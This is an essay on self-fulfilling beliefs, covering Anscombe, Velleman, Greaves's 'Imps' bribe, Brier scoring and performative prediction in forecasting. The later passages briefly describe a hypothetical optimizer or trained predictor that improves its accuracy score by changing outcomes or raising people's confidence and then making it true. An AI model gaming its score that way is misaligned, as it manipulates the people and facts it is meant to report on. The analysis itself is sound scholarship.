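Anscombe's own example is a man who directs the construction of a building only by giving orders. He can't see the building and gets no reports about it. She says he has practical knowledge of what the workers do, although she admits he would need a superhuman imagination.

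A thought doesn't count as knowledge just because it matches an event. In an example of Wittgenstein's that Anscombe discusses, leaves blowing in the wind say "Now I'll go this way" just as the wind takes them that way. Schwenkler denies that the leaves have practical knowledge of their movements, because they have no power over where they go. A shopper's thought, by contrast, guides what he does. If he means to buy butter and finds margarine in his hand, he will put it back.

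Many philosophers who don't accept the rest of Anscombe's theory agree that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, Paul Grice noticed that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not do it". He worried that if people could form such beliefs just by deciding, without evidence, decisions would be cases of "licensed wishful thinking". He concluded that people infer what they will do from what they have decided and what they know of their abilities.

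David Velleman went further and held that an intention *is* a belief, an expectation that fulfils itself because the person wants it fulfilled. In his early work he explained this by people's desire to know what they are doing, which they can satisfy by doing what they expect to do. Michael Bratman objected that someone who expects to trip over a step should then feel just as strongly moved to trip.

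Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, distinguishes philosophers who identify intentions with beliefs, as Velleman does, from those who say only that an intention comes with a belief. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, also identify intentions with beliefs, but hold that practical reasoning makes these beliefs rational. On their view, Ana's belief that she will be at the café rests on her reasons for going there, such as wanting breakfast.

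Their disagreement affects how strong an example Ana's breakfast is. Grice thinks her decision leads both to her going and to her belief that she will go, so the belief doesn't make itself true, while Velleman thinks it does. On either view, she knows where she will be through a state of mind that she will then act to match.

### Ten carbon copies

Davidson objects to Anscombe with the example of a man who writes heavily on a stack of paper, intending to make ten legible carbon copies. The man does not "know, or believe with any confidence" that he is succeeding (quoted in Shepherd and Carter 2022). Yet Davidson is certain that, if all ten copies are legible, the man is making them intentionally. *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* (2022) calls this the most famous counterexample to the claim that nobody does anything intentionally without knowing it.

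One reply is that the man intends only to try. But then he will have done everything he intended even if the bottom four sheets are blank, which he would probably deny. Shepherd and Carter mention another reply, that he isn't making the copies intentionally. That is also hard to accept, since he wanted ten copies, pressed hard to get them and got them because he pressed hard. Kieran Setiya adopts a weaker claim instead, that someone who forms an intention becomes more confident of success than he would otherwise be. *What is the Moral of Davidson's Carbon Copier?* argues that the original claim is worth keeping.

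Michael Thompson answers that Davidson has left out what people ordinarily do, which is to check the sheets and write again if the lower ones are blank. Thompson says that someone working this way is already making ten copies at the first stroke and knows it throughout, just as someone can be baking a cake before there is any cake. That seems right if the man has time and spare paper, but not if he has only one attempt and must hand over the stack without looking.

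Schwenkler finds a similar gap in one of Anscombe's examples, in which a man pumps poisoned water to a house to kill the people who live there. Suppose the pipe is unreliable, though he has no idea, and happens to be holding today. He is supplying the house intentionally but does not know that he is, because he could too easily have failed. If someone then warns him about the pipe and gives him a device that measures the poison at the house, he can know by watching the level rise. Schwenkler still counts this as practical knowledge, because the man uses what he sees to keep his action on course. Schwenkler also does not require certainty. If nine out of ten pumps led to the house and the man had picked one of the nine, he might well know that he was supplying it.

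Even if Davidson is right that people sometimes act intentionally without knowing what they are doing, it does not follow that they can never know a fact through the intention that produces it. If the same man used a photocopier that had never failed him, he would know that he was making ten copies, though they would match his intention in just the way the carbon copies did. With the carbon paper, he lacks a good reason to think that the pressure of his pen will reach the tenth sheet. Setiya suggests that he lacks know-how. Ana can know that she will walk to the café because she knows how to walk there, whereas hardly anyone has mastered marking ten sheets at once.

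### Timetables and promises

A passenger reads in the timetable that her train leaves at 8.14 tomorrow. If the railway is reliable, she knows when the train will leave. The driver and the signallers consult the timetable and make the train leave at 8.14, whereas the detective's list records what happened. If the train left at 8.20, the company would apologize for the delay rather than correct the timetable.

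A train can leave at a certain time because that time was printed in the timetable, even if the planners chose a different one. Suppose that they chose 8.14 and the printer made it 8.41. By the time anyone notices, thousands of passengers have the timetable, and the company runs the train at 8.41 because it always stands by what it has published. The passenger still knows when the train leaves, because she was relying on the company to run its trains by its timetable, and it does. When there is no misprint, someone might object that the timetable and the departure both follow from the planners' decision, so that neither follows the other, and Goldman's causal theory could treat the case in that way. The objection doesn't apply to the misprint, because the planners never chose 8.41.

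This is very close to Ana's position with her leaflet. If her café had a policy of honouring its old leaflets, as some shops honour an out-of-date price, she too could know that it opened at eight. But it has no such policy. It will open at eight because a friend went to see the owner, and she can't tell from an old leaflet what her friends will do.

Promises work like timetables. Suppose a neighbour has promised to return Ana's ladder on Saturday. On Saturday he would rather stay in bed, but he brings the ladder back because he gave his word. He makes his actions fit what he said, and if Ana had good reason to think that he keeps his promises, she knew on Friday that she would get the ladder back. Her belief may have helped bring this about, since he doesn't like to let down people who are counting on him.

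Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, gives a simpler example of a belief that affects other people. A child's belief that she will be fed may prompt a parent to begin feeding her. He argues that such a belief is ordinary in one respect, since it is correct only if the food arrives, even though the food arrives because of the belief. If the child expects food because her parents have always looked after her, it would be strange to deny that she knows it is coming just because her expectant face reminded them.

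But suppose the neighbour has forgotten his promise. He comes round on Saturday to borrow a saw, and brings the ladder only because it has been cluttering his hall. Ana was right that she would have the ladder back, and she had a good reason to think so, but she didn't know it, because the promise she relied on played no part in the ladder's return.

If one train in five leaves late, a passenger who reads the timetable may know when her train is due but not when it will leave.

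### Telling Temp about the helper

Suppose Temp learns about the broken thermometer and the dependable helper from someone he has good reason to trust. When he next reads 20 on the dial, he knows that the room is at 20 degrees, although the dial, the heating and the helper have not changed. He uses the reading as the passenger uses her timetable, to find out what somebody else will bring about.

But he has to use what he has heard. If he takes the story for a joke and goes on trusting the thermometer as an ordinary one, he doesn't know the temperature. Hearing about the helper also doesn't give him knowledge if the helper is so drowsy that he could easily have left the room cold.

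Now suppose that nobody has told Temp anything, but he has checked the reading against his own good thermometer hundreds of times, and the two have always agreed. This case is harder, because he could draw either of two conclusions. He might conclude that the thermometer on the wall works, and infer that the room is at 20. His reasoning then depends on a falsehood, like that of Goldman's man with the lava, so he doesn't know the temperature. Or he might conclude only that the room is always at the temperature the dial shows, for whatever reason. That is true, and the helper who made the two agree in the past is doing so again today. Temp then knows the temperature without knowing why the reading is a good guide to it, as people knew that willow bark eased pain before they knew why.

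Even so, Temp's record can support his belief less than it seems to. If he opened a window, he would probably expect the reading to fall, but the helper would warm the room instead. The record also helps him only if the past agreement has the same source as today's. If the wall thermometer worked until last night, then broke, and the helper took over this morning, his record comes from a working thermometer and gives him no grounds to expect the reason he is right today.

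In a third version, the helper works from a plan. Each morning he writes down a temperature, sets the dial to show it and heats the room to match. The plan now determines both the reading and the room's temperature, and neither depends on the other. If a common cause was enough for Ernie to know about his rubbish, perhaps it should be enough for Temp to know the temperature.

As long as Temp takes the dial for a thermometer, though, he is still relying on the wrong connection and doesn't know the temperature. This verdict is less secure than the one on the original case. Many heating systems have a panel that displays the chosen temperature, and people who read it as a setting can know how warm the room is. A hotel guest may see "20" on the wall without asking himself whether it is a setting or a measurement. It seems harsh to say he doesn't know the temperature if he is relying only on the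 hotel to keep its rooms at the temperature on the panel.

### What the helper knows

In the original case, Temp doesn't know the temperature but the helper almost certainly does. The helper has read the broken thermometer, decided to bring the room to 20 degrees and turned the dial. If he has a working thermometer of his own, he can also check the result. He is like Aquinas's builder and, unlike Anscombe's director, he can see his work. If he had turned a dial that sometimes sticks and hadn't checked the result, he would be more like the man with the carbon paper, and might be right about the temperature without knowing it.

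Unlike Aquinas's visitor, Temp isn't learning from the room. He could learn from it by feeling how warm it is, or he could ask the helper the temperature. But being right because of somebody else's knowledge doesn't give him that knowledge.

Ana's friend can use her belief as evidence. Suppose he has arranged for the café to open at whatever time Ana thinks it does, but has forgotten what time that was. He can find out by asking her. When she says eight, he learns that the café opens at eight, although Ana still doesn't know that it does.

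The same goes for an optimizer that changes opening hours across a city, if it can know anything. To choose its actions, it has to find out what people believe and what the facts are, and then check that the two agree. It would probably know more about opening hours than anyone else in the city. If it makes 1,000 people's belief true by moving one café's opening to eight, the optimizer may be the only one that gains knowledge.

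A belief can be made true without anyone knowing that it will be. A wiring fault that connected the thermometer to the heating would keep Temp's beliefs just as accurate without anybody knowing why. In Merton's example, the depositors together made the bank insolvent, but on Wednesday, when the queue had only begun to form, perhaps nobody in the city knew that the bank would fail.

### Grounds that reach what makes the belief true

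A person can therefore know a fact that somebody produced to match a representation, but she must be right through the connection she relies on, as Temp and Ana were not. In other words, *her grounds for believing it must connect with what makes it true*. The passenger's grounds include the railway's practice of running trains to its timetable, and that practice makes the train leave when she expects. An agent's grounds are her decision and her ability to carry it out, which together bring about what she has decided.

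To "connect" in this sense, a person's grounds have to support her belief through whatever makes it true. A causal link is not enough, since Ana's leaflet helped to cause the café's new hours but was not evidence that a friend would step in. In the case of the forgotten promise, Ana's grounds supported her belief through the neighbour's sense of obligation, but his only motive was that he wanted a saw.

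This condition explains why telling Temp about the helper can give him knowledge without changing the room. But it is not a complete account of knowledge. Barney meets it, so those who deny that he knows will want to add a condition such as safety. It also leaves open how much a person must understand about the connection, as the hotel guest's case shows.

It also has a curious consequence for Ana. Suppose her friend confesses that he will get the café to open at whatever hour she believes it opens, and she has every reason to trust him. If she still believes it will open at eight, she can now know that she is right, because she is relying on the arrangement that will make it so. But she would have been just as right if she had believed seven or ten, and nothing her friend has told her favours eight over any other hour.

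## Whether it is rational to believe what believing would make true

Suppose Ana has lost her leaflet and now has no opinion about when the café opens. The owner would otherwise open at nine, but Ana's friend has promised to get him to open at whatever hour she comes to believe he will. She would like her coffee at seven. If she could make herself believe that the café opens at seven, she would be right, but it is not obvious that this would make the belief reasonable.

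The philosopher William James thought that confidence ahead of the evidence could be reasonable in a similar case. He imagined being stuck on a climb in the Alps, where the only way out was a terrible leap. He had never made such a jump, so he had no evidence that he could. If he felt sure of himself, his confidence would steady his feet and he might well get across. If he was afraid, or thought it wrong to rely on anything he hadn't verified, he would hesitate until he was exhausted, jump in despair and fall.

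James's climber has a good practical reason to be confident, since he wants to live. The dispute is about whether his confidence is also *epistemically* rational, which means rational as a view of what is true, regardless of what else he gains from it. A man might be happier believing that his wife is faithful, but if all his evidence points the other way, the belief is epistemically irrational. The climber's case is different because his belief, unlike the husband's, helps to make itself true.

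### Permission to believe

David Velleman gave the most ambitious defence of such beliefs, building on his view that intentions are self-fulfilling beliefs. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* how this can let a person choose between two conflicting statements. Someone deciding on a drink can say "I'll have tea" or "I'll have coffee", and whichever she affirms will be correct. Velleman called this *epistemic freedom*, and he thought it explained much of what people mean when they say the future is open.

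*Self-Fulfilling Beliefs and Doxastic Voluntarism in contemporary epistemology* discusses a man who will become a millionaire solely because he believes he will. Velleman would give him a "license" to believe it, because the belief will turn out true. The evidence is neutral until he forms a belief, so his wish for the money can decide what he believes. Wanting something to be true is normally a bad reason to believe it, because the wish has no bearing on whether the belief will be true, but in this case the belief will be true if he adopts it.

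Other philosophers have used such cases to defend *permissivism*, the view that one body of evidence can permit more than one attitude to the same claim. Their opponents defend *uniqueness*, the view that a body of evidence permits at most one. Marxen's *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* quotes an example from Matthew Kopec and Michael Titelbaum. God promises you that if you believe it will rain in Canberra tomorrow, it will rain, and that if you believe it won't, it won't. Permissivists argue that you would be justified in holding either belief, because whichever you held would be certain to be true.

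This is a clever argument for permissivism. When two people disagree about the same evidence, at least one of them is normally wrong, and a permissivist has to explain why that person was still reasonable. The Canberra case avoids this problem because a person could have formed either belief without any risk of error.

### Having a true belief and believing what is true

Antill replies that Velleman has confused the aim of acquiring a true belief with the aim of believing what is true. The two aims usually require the same thing, because a person who wants a true belief about the café's hours has to find out what the hours are. But Ana can establish that she would be right if she believed the café will open at seven, without establishing that it will. Antill thinks that belief has the second aim, and that Ana therefore should not believe that the café will open at seven for the sake of an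 early coffee, and could not do so even if she tried.

An everyday example from Marxen supports this reply. Your toothbrush is good for another month. You know that if you became convinced you would never use it again, you would throw it away, which would make the belief true. Nobody would think this is a reason to believe you have used your toothbrush for the last time.

Marxen also argues from the premise that if it is rational for someone to believe a claim, it should be rational for her to act as if the claim is probably true. Friedrich's careful records show that he rarely has a terrible day at work. When he does, it is nearly always because he was convinced beforehand that the day would be terrible, which depressed him. He knows all this, and he has good reason to expect that he won't believe today will be terrible.

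Marxen discusses Friedrich, whose day would be terrible if he believed it would be. After a terrible day, Friedrich has to see his therapist during the next day's lunch break. Tomorrow, that would mean cancelling lunch with his inflexible in-laws and buying them an expensive present to make up for it. If today were probably going to be terrible, he should start making these arrangements now. But it probably won't be, so making them now would be absurd. Marxen concludes that it isn't rational for Friedrich to believe that today will be terrible, even though the belief would be true if he held it.

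Bets show why the principle says "probably true" rather than "true". Liz's parents have told her she was born in England, and it is rational for her to believe them. Someone offers her a bet in which she wins a dollar if they are right and loses her home if they are wrong. She should accept the bet if she can take it for granted that she was born in England, but she would be foolish to accept it if that is only probable.

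A defender of Velleman can object that Friedrich shouldn't act on a belief he doesn't have. If he did believe today would be terrible, it would be sensible to cancel the lunch. Marxen anticipates something like this and answers that what people actually believe can't settle what it is rational for them to do. If a sexist driver ignores his partner's reliable directions and believes the right exit is the wrong one, his belief doesn't make it rational to drive past it. This example shows that an irrational belief doesn't make an action rational, but it doesn't quite show that a belief must be fit to act on before Friedrich adopts it, which is all the defender needs to deny.

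The argument is also strongest when the claim is improbable to begin with, as Friedrich's is. James's climber has no evidence either way. Marxen's cases show only that the climber's belief isn't justified merely because it would be true if he held it. They leave open whether something else could justify it.

Marxen argues separately, in *Closing the Case on Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, that two attractive principles conflict. The first is that if it is rational to believe something, it is also rational to believe the weaker claim made by adding "or" and another statement. The second is that it is rational to believe whatever is likely to be true if believed. Marxen keeps the first and rejects the second.

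Ana's case illustrates the clash. If she believed that the café opens at seven, it would, so the second principle allows her to believe it. The first principle then allows her to believe that *either the café opens at seven or the library has burnt down*. But her friend has promised to act only on a belief about the hour. If Ana believed the "either–or" claim without believing its first half, he would do nothing, the café would open at nine, and the library would still be standing, making the claim false. The claim is improbable whether or not she believes it, so it would be strange if she could rationally believe it.

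Velleman's defender could answer that Ana may believe the weaker claim only if she also believes the stronger one, in which case both will be true. That is consistent, but it gives up a common assumption about reasons. Ordinarily, if Ana has good enough reason to believe that the café opens at seven, the same reason supports the weaker claim, whether or not she believes the stronger one.

Some defenders of uniqueness go further than Antill and Marxen and deny that epistemic rationality governs self-fulfilling beliefs at all. They hold that rational belief tracks truths that are independent of the mind. They point out that settling on a self-fulfilling belief feels different from finding something out, follows different norms and relates differently to the evidence. On this view, the Canberra case is not a counterexample to uniqueness, because choosing between rain and no rain doesn't involve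 weighing evidence.

The view can't be quite right in requiring that the truth be independent of the mind, because people have rational beliefs about their own pains and plans. It needs to say that the truth must be independent of *the belief in question*. Even then it goes too far if it implies that evidence has no bearing on a belief that affects its own truth once someone holds it. Suppose Ana's evidence indicates that the café opens at nine, but she wakes from a dream convinced that it opens at seven. Once she remembers her friend's promise to make her belief true, she can rely on that promise, and it would be odd to tell her to give the belief up.

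So Velleman is right that Ana's belief can be rational once she has it, even though, as his critics correctly point out, her evidence didn't lead her to it. Similarly, a climber who has always been confident, and who knows that confident people usually get across, can rationally expect to succeed. His frightened companion can't reach the same conclusion by reasoning, though something else, such as alcohol, might bring him to believe it.

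### How to score a degree of belief

In the examples so far, people either believe something or they don't. But the climber might be fairly sure that he will make it, and how sure he is may affect his chances. Philosophers call his degree of belief a *credence* and represent it as a number from 0 (certain that he won't make it) to 1 (certain that he will).

A credence of 0.7 in rain is closer to the truth if it rains than if it doesn't, even though the credence itself is neither true nor false. The most popular measure of this closeness is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the credence and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). A credence of 0.7 in rain scores 0.3², or 0.09, if it rains and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. The scores of several credences can be added or averaged.

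When a claim has a chance *q* of being true, someone with credence *x* in it can expect a score of

*q*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *q*)*x*² = (*x* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is the squared distance between her credence and the chance. The second depends only on how uncertain the outcome is. If the chance of rain is 0.7, the best expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and only a credence of exactly 0.7 achieves it. A person who rounds up to certainty can expect 0.3. This makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*, one under which an honest forecast does best, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

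If her credence does affect the outcome, *q* depends on *x*, and she can improve her expected score in two ways. She can bring her credence closer to the chance, which shrinks the first term, or choose a credence that makes the outcome more predictable, which shrinks the second.

### Greaves's three cases

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves published a set of cases in which these two ways of improving the score conflict. Konek and Levinstein quote three of them and work through the mathematics.

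In *Promotion*, Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she seems to lack confidence, and she is bad at pretending. If her credence that she will get the promotion is *x*, her chance of getting it is 1 − *x*. Her expected score, where lower is better, is (1 − *x*)³ + *x*³. If she is certain either way, she is sure to be wrong and scores 1. Her best score is 0.25, at *x* = 1/2. This is also the only *fixed point*, meaning a credence that equals the chance it produces.

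In *Leap*, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm like James's climber. If his credence that he will get across is *x*, his chance of doing so is also *x*, so every credence is a fixed point. The first term in the formula is therefore always zero, and Bob's expected score is *x*(1 − *x*). This score is worst, at 0.25, when his credence is 0.5, and perfect when he is certain of success or certain of failure. For someone who cares only about accuracy, being sure of falling to his death is as good as being sure of landing safely. James had a reason to prefer confidence only because he also wanted to survive.

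The third case, *Imps*, has caused the most trouble. Emily is walking in a garden and can clearly see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse nearby. They can read her mind, and each will come out to play with chance 1 − *x*/2, where *x* is her credence that there is a child in front of her.

If Emily is certain that there is a child in front of her, *x* is 1, and each of the ten others has a 1/2 chance of coming out. Her best option is then a credence of 1/2 about each, which gives an inaccuracy of 0.25 per child, or 2.5 in all. If she instead becomes certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain that they will. Her total inaccuracy is then 1, all from her false belief about the child she can see. Greaves calls this an "epistemic bribe".

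Emily can't do better with a compromise. If she matches her other credences to the chances, her total expected score is

(1 − *x*)² + 10 × (*x*/2)(1 − *x*/2) = 1 + 3*x* − 1.5*x*²,

which rises steadily from 1 to 2.5 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. The more she trusts her eyes, the less accurate she can expect to be overall.

| Case | Chance when credence is *x* | Expected Brier score | Most accurate credence to adopt |
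|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1 − *x* | (1 − *x*)³ + *x*³ | 1/2 |
| Leap | *x* | *x*(1 − *x*) | 0 or 1 |
| Imps | 1 − *x*/2 for each of ten children | 1 + 3*x* − 1.5*x*² | 0 |

### Why the bribe matters

The case challenges *accuracy-first epistemology*, which holds that accuracy is the fundamental epistemic good and that the rules of rational belief are good means of achieving it. Supporters of the theory have used it to explain several rules, including the rule that credences should obey the laws of probability. But if rational belief is whatever leads to the most accuracy, Emily ought to deny that there is a child in front of her. Almost everyone thinks this would be irrational, however accurate it made her other beliefs. Many have therefore taken *Imps* to refute the view that rational belief maximizes accuracy.

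Whether Emily does best to believe her eyes depends on the number of children in the summerhouse. If there were *n*, her expected total Brier score would be 1 + (*n*/4 − 1)(2*x* − *x*²). With fewer than four, she does best to believe her eyes. With exactly four, her expected total is 1 whatever she thinks about the child on the grass, and with five or more, she does best to deny that the child is there. But an argument against denying what one can see shouldn't depend on how many children are indoors.

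Changing the scoring rule doesn't help much either. The logarithmic score, a common alternative, gives a person a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of her credence in whatever turned out to be the case. The penalty for being certain of a falsehood is then infinite, so Emily should not be certain that the child isn't there. But believing her eyes would give her a total penalty of about 6.9, while reducing her credence in the child to roughly 0.06 would give her only about 4.2. She would still do best to be nearly sure that the child isn't there. Konek and Levinstein accept that taking this particular bribe improves accuracy only on some measures, but say that for any measure of accuracy there is a case in which taking a bribe improves it.

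### Judging the state or the act

Konek and Levinstein want to keep accuracy as the fundamental good and still say that Emily should believe her eyes. They distinguish the *state* of having certain credences from the *act* of adopting them. Let *w* stand for a complete way things might be, and I(*p*, *w*) for how inaccurate credences *p* would be if things were that way. They then assess the two differently:

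- State: add up *c*(*w*) × I(*p*, *w*) over every *w*.
- Act: add up *c*(*w* ‖ *p*) × I(*p*, *w*) over every *w*.

Here *c*(*w*) is how likely the person thinks *w* is as things stand, and *c*(*w* ‖ *p*) is how likely she thinks *w* would be if she adopted *p*. Assessing the act, unlike assessing the state, takes into account the effects of adopting the credences.

Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. All ten children are on their way out, and her total score is 1. As things stand, she would do better to be certain about all eleven children, including the one in front of her, which would give her a score of 0. But if she switched to those credences, each of the ten would have only an even chance of coming out, and her expected score would worsen to 5.

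Konek and Levinstein count a person as epistemically irrational if, given her evidence, she ought to prefer some other state to her own. Emily is irrational if she takes the bribe, because she ought to prefer a state that includes believing that the child she can see is there. In *Promotion*, Alice passes this test only if her credence is 1/2. If her credence is 0.2, she knows that her chance of promotion is 0.8, so she should prefer a credence of 0.8. In *Leap*, Bob passes whatever his credence is.

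Whether that last verdict supports permissivism depends on what counts as Bob's evidence. Konek and Levinstein assume that people can tell what their own credences are. If so, a Bob with a credence of 0.3 and a Bob with a credence of 0.9 have different evidence about their chances, and each Bob's evidence supports his own credence. Permissivists would have to argue that Bob had just one body of evidence before he settled on a credence, and that this evidence allowed him to settle on any credence.

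Their treatment of *Imps* needs one more assumption. Once Emily has taken the bribe, she is certain that there is no child on the grass, so by her own credences she has made no mistake. To say that she should prefer another state, they add the principle that she should go by the chances her evidence gives her when these conflict with her credences. They admit that this is not a general rule, because someone could offer a bribe for having inaccurate credences about the chances themselves.

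They ignore the act because they think assessing it is a practical matter, even for someone who wants only accuracy. Building the Large Hadron Collider led to many accurate beliefs about particles, and reading your sister's diary might lead to accurate beliefs about her, yet nobody is epistemically irrational for leaving the diary shut. In the same way, they argue, Emily makes no epistemic mistake by passing up a credence that would have made her more accurate. They add that she might have two mental switches that would give her the same credences, though only one switch would affect the children. A person who cared only about accuracy would then have to choose between the switches, even though both would leave her with the same beliefs.

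They also accept that in some situations no credence is rational. In a more extreme version of *Promotion*, the boss is certain to promote Alice if her credence is below 1/2 and certain not to otherwise. Whatever credence she has, she should prefer a very different one. Konek and Levinstein blame this on the world, and compare her situation to a choice between two buttons rigged so that whichever one a person prefers will pay her less.

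### Is accuracy like a present or a car?

Jennifer Carr objects that this reply gives up the point of the approach. If the rules of rational belief are supposed to be good means to accuracy, it is hard to see why they should require Emily to have credences that she knows will be less accurate than others she could have had. Konek and Levinstein answer with an analogy. One way to make sure your partner wants your birthday present is to buy socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. Another is to pay attention to what she wants. The pill may be more reliable, but only paying attention is a good way of choosing a present, because it fits the present to her wishes. They say that rational belief is a good means to accuracy in the same sense, because it fits credences to the world.

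Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, answers with an analogy from the used-car trade. A trader can acquire either of two cars with the same current market value. He knows the new car will lose value as soon as he acquires it and the used one will not. He values a car for its price, not for how it came to have that price, but he would be a poor trader if he ignored how acquiring it would change the price. Likewise, if accuracy is something to be acquired, Emily should consider how adopting a credence will affect its accuracy.

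Which analogy is better depends on why accuracy matters. With presents, people care about the attention behind the match as well as the match itself, while the trader cares only about the money. A view on which accuracy is the only fundamental epistemic good looks more like the trader's. Konek and Levinstein insist that the match come about in the right way, so they seem to value the belief following the fact, as well as the match itself. They would deny this and say they are only being careful about what they are assessing. But someone who agrees with them about Emily may well do so because of how the match comes about.

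Others take the trader's side. Richard Pettigrew accepts that Emily should take the bribe, and tries to explain why this seems wrong. According to Marxen, Pettigrew thinks people judge credences by checking whether they fit the evidence, a rule of thumb that is far easier than calculating expected accuracy and nearly always gives the same answer. It goes wrong only in bizarre cases like *Imps*, where a credence affects its own accuracy.

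Self-fulfilling credences can be quite ordinary. Marxen describes a student called Sony, who has to take a course on mathematical proofs. He will do well if he does some unpleasant preparation first, and he will do it unless he becomes too pessimistic. Going by his past, there is an even chance that he will avoid the pessimism. A credence of 1/2 that he will do badly seems right, and it has an expected score of 0.25. If he were instead certain that he would do badly, he would almost surely skip the preparation and fail, so his expected score would be close to 0. On the theory that Pettigrew defends, it would therefore be irrational for Sony to keep his sensible credence of 1/2. The reply that intuition is unreliable in strange cases is reasonable for mind-reading children, but it is not much help here, because plenty of students are in Sony's position before an exam.

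Carr's second criticism, which Marxen also reports, is that assessing a credence by how accurate it would be once adopted can require people in self-fulfilling cases to break the standard Bayesian rule for revising credences in light of new evidence. Accuracy-first philosophers had hoped to derive that rule from the pursuit of accuracy, so they have to decide what they meant by pursuing accuracy.

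### When someone else makes the belief true

Emily, Bob and Sony all know that their credences affect the facts, unlike Ana in the original story. Her leaflet made her belief reasonable whether or not her friend went to see the owner. His visit made it true but no more rational. Nothing in Antill's or Marxen's arguments counts against her for holding it.

Accuracy-first philosophers cannot fault the state Ana ends up in either. Konek and Levinstein imagine that God believes there is light when there is none, and that the belief brings light about. A belief is good to the extent that it is accurate, so God's belief has epistemic value only once it becomes true. By that standard, Ana's belief is as good on the night before as it would have been if the café had always opened at eight.

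The friend performed an act, so the distinction between states and acts gives him no reason against it. Konek and Levinstein agree that someone who cared only about accuracy should *do* whatever leads to the most of it, and would think Emily's bribe worth taking for such a person. Their advice to refuse it is about what to believe. An optimizer that changes a café's opening hours to make people's beliefs accurate isn't deciding what to believe about the café, so the advice doesn't apply to it.

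Scoring credences instead of counting true beliefs changes what such an optimizer would do. Suppose Ana's credence that the café opens at eight is 0.8. If it opens at nine, her score is 0.64, where lower is better. If the friend gets it to open at eight, her score falls to 0.04, but it can't fall further unless her credence changes. If he tells her the real hours, and she trusts him enough to reduce her credence in eight to 0.02, her score falls to 0.0004. Informing her now has a small advantage, because it can change her confidence as well as whether she is right. Changing the world can't improve the score of a credence of 1/2, which is 0.25 whether or not the café opens at eight.

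The advantage is easily lost, because an optimizer could raise people's confidence in whatever they already half believed and then make it true. It could also change the café's hours and then announce them, so that everyone who trusted the announcement would become both certain and correct.

More importantly, Ana usually has a reason for wanting to know when the café opens. She may have to tell a colleague where to meet her, or decide when to set her alarm. Marxen thinks that rationality guides people towards true propositions rather than true beliefs, and the difference matters when Ana asks her friend for help with her plans. The answer "It opens whenever you think it does" guarantees her a true belief but doesn't help her decide when to set her alarm.

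## Predictors that score well by changing outcomes

An answer that named an hour would help Ana more, but publishing it might change when the café opens. People who forecast elections, prices or epidemics often have this problem, and some of them earn more when their forecasts are accurate. Developers put a computer program in a similar position when they train it to make predictions that score well.

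Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecaster's estimate of the chance that a new play will sell out. Readers who see a high figure hurry to book. With a forecast of 0 the play would have a 30% chance of selling out, with a forecast of 1 it would have an 80% chance, and in between the chance rises steadily. If *p* is the forecast and *f*(*p*) is the chance that results from publishing it, then

*f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*.

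The newspaper pays the forecaster according to the Brier score, so a lower expected score means more money.

A forecast that influences the outcome it predicts is a *performative prediction*. Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term in machine learning in 2020. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces it to what philosophers of language call "performative utterances", such as "I promise", which do something instead of describing it.

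### Can a public forecast be right?

A forecast of 0.5 for the play would be wrong, because publishing it would raise the chance to 0.55. A forecast of 0.55 would make the chance 0.575. Only a forecast of 0.6 would still be correct after people read it, so 0.6 is the fixed point.

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it false. In 1954, Herbert Simon used a theorem from topology to answer him for election polls, and *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani 1954) did the same for market prices. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that they assumed that the quantity being forecast stays within limits and responds continuously to the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.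 Under those conditions, at least one public forecast comes true.

If the probability of an event changes without jumps as the forecast changes, at least one forecast must equal the probability it produces. When the forecast is 0, the resulting probability can't be lower than the forecast, and when the forecast is 1, it can't be higher, so the two must be equal somewhere from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to several quantities at once.

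Neither assumption is trivial. Alice's boss promotes her only if her confidence is below one-half, and because that response jumps at one-half, no credence of hers could be right. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986) claimed in *Predictability and Reflexivity* only that *most* self-defeating forecasts leave room for at least one correct forecast.

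A correct forecast may also exist that no one can find. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know how the public will react to the forecast, including how much people will believe it.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes much of this difficulty. A forecaster who doesn't know *f* can publish forecasts, watch what happens and adjust, using methods that work even against an opponent who picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. To make a new forecast, she chooses one of her earlier forecasting rules at random and applies it. Perdomo proves that these forecasts match the outcomes on average, including within groups of similar people or similar forecasts. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

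The proof doesn't require reactions to be continuous. Alice's boss could receive a forecast just below one-half on half the occasions and just above it on the others. He would promote her half the time, so the forecasts would be about right unless someone checked the lower and higher forecasts separately.

But Perdomo also shows that a forecaster can pass every such test while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. If she tells everyone in Bob's position at the chasm that they have a 50% chance of making it across, and they believe her, she will be perfectly calibrated but will have made every jump as unpredictable as possible.

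There can also be several fixed points, as there were for Bob. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example that might have come from Merton. A newspaper publishes a computer's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and the chance of a run depends on the forecast:

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

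The computer's forecast would be correct at 10%, 60% or 90%, because the chance of a run depends on which number the newspaper prints. The newspaper therefore couldn't find a single true chance by researching the bank's loans.

### The best-scoring forecast

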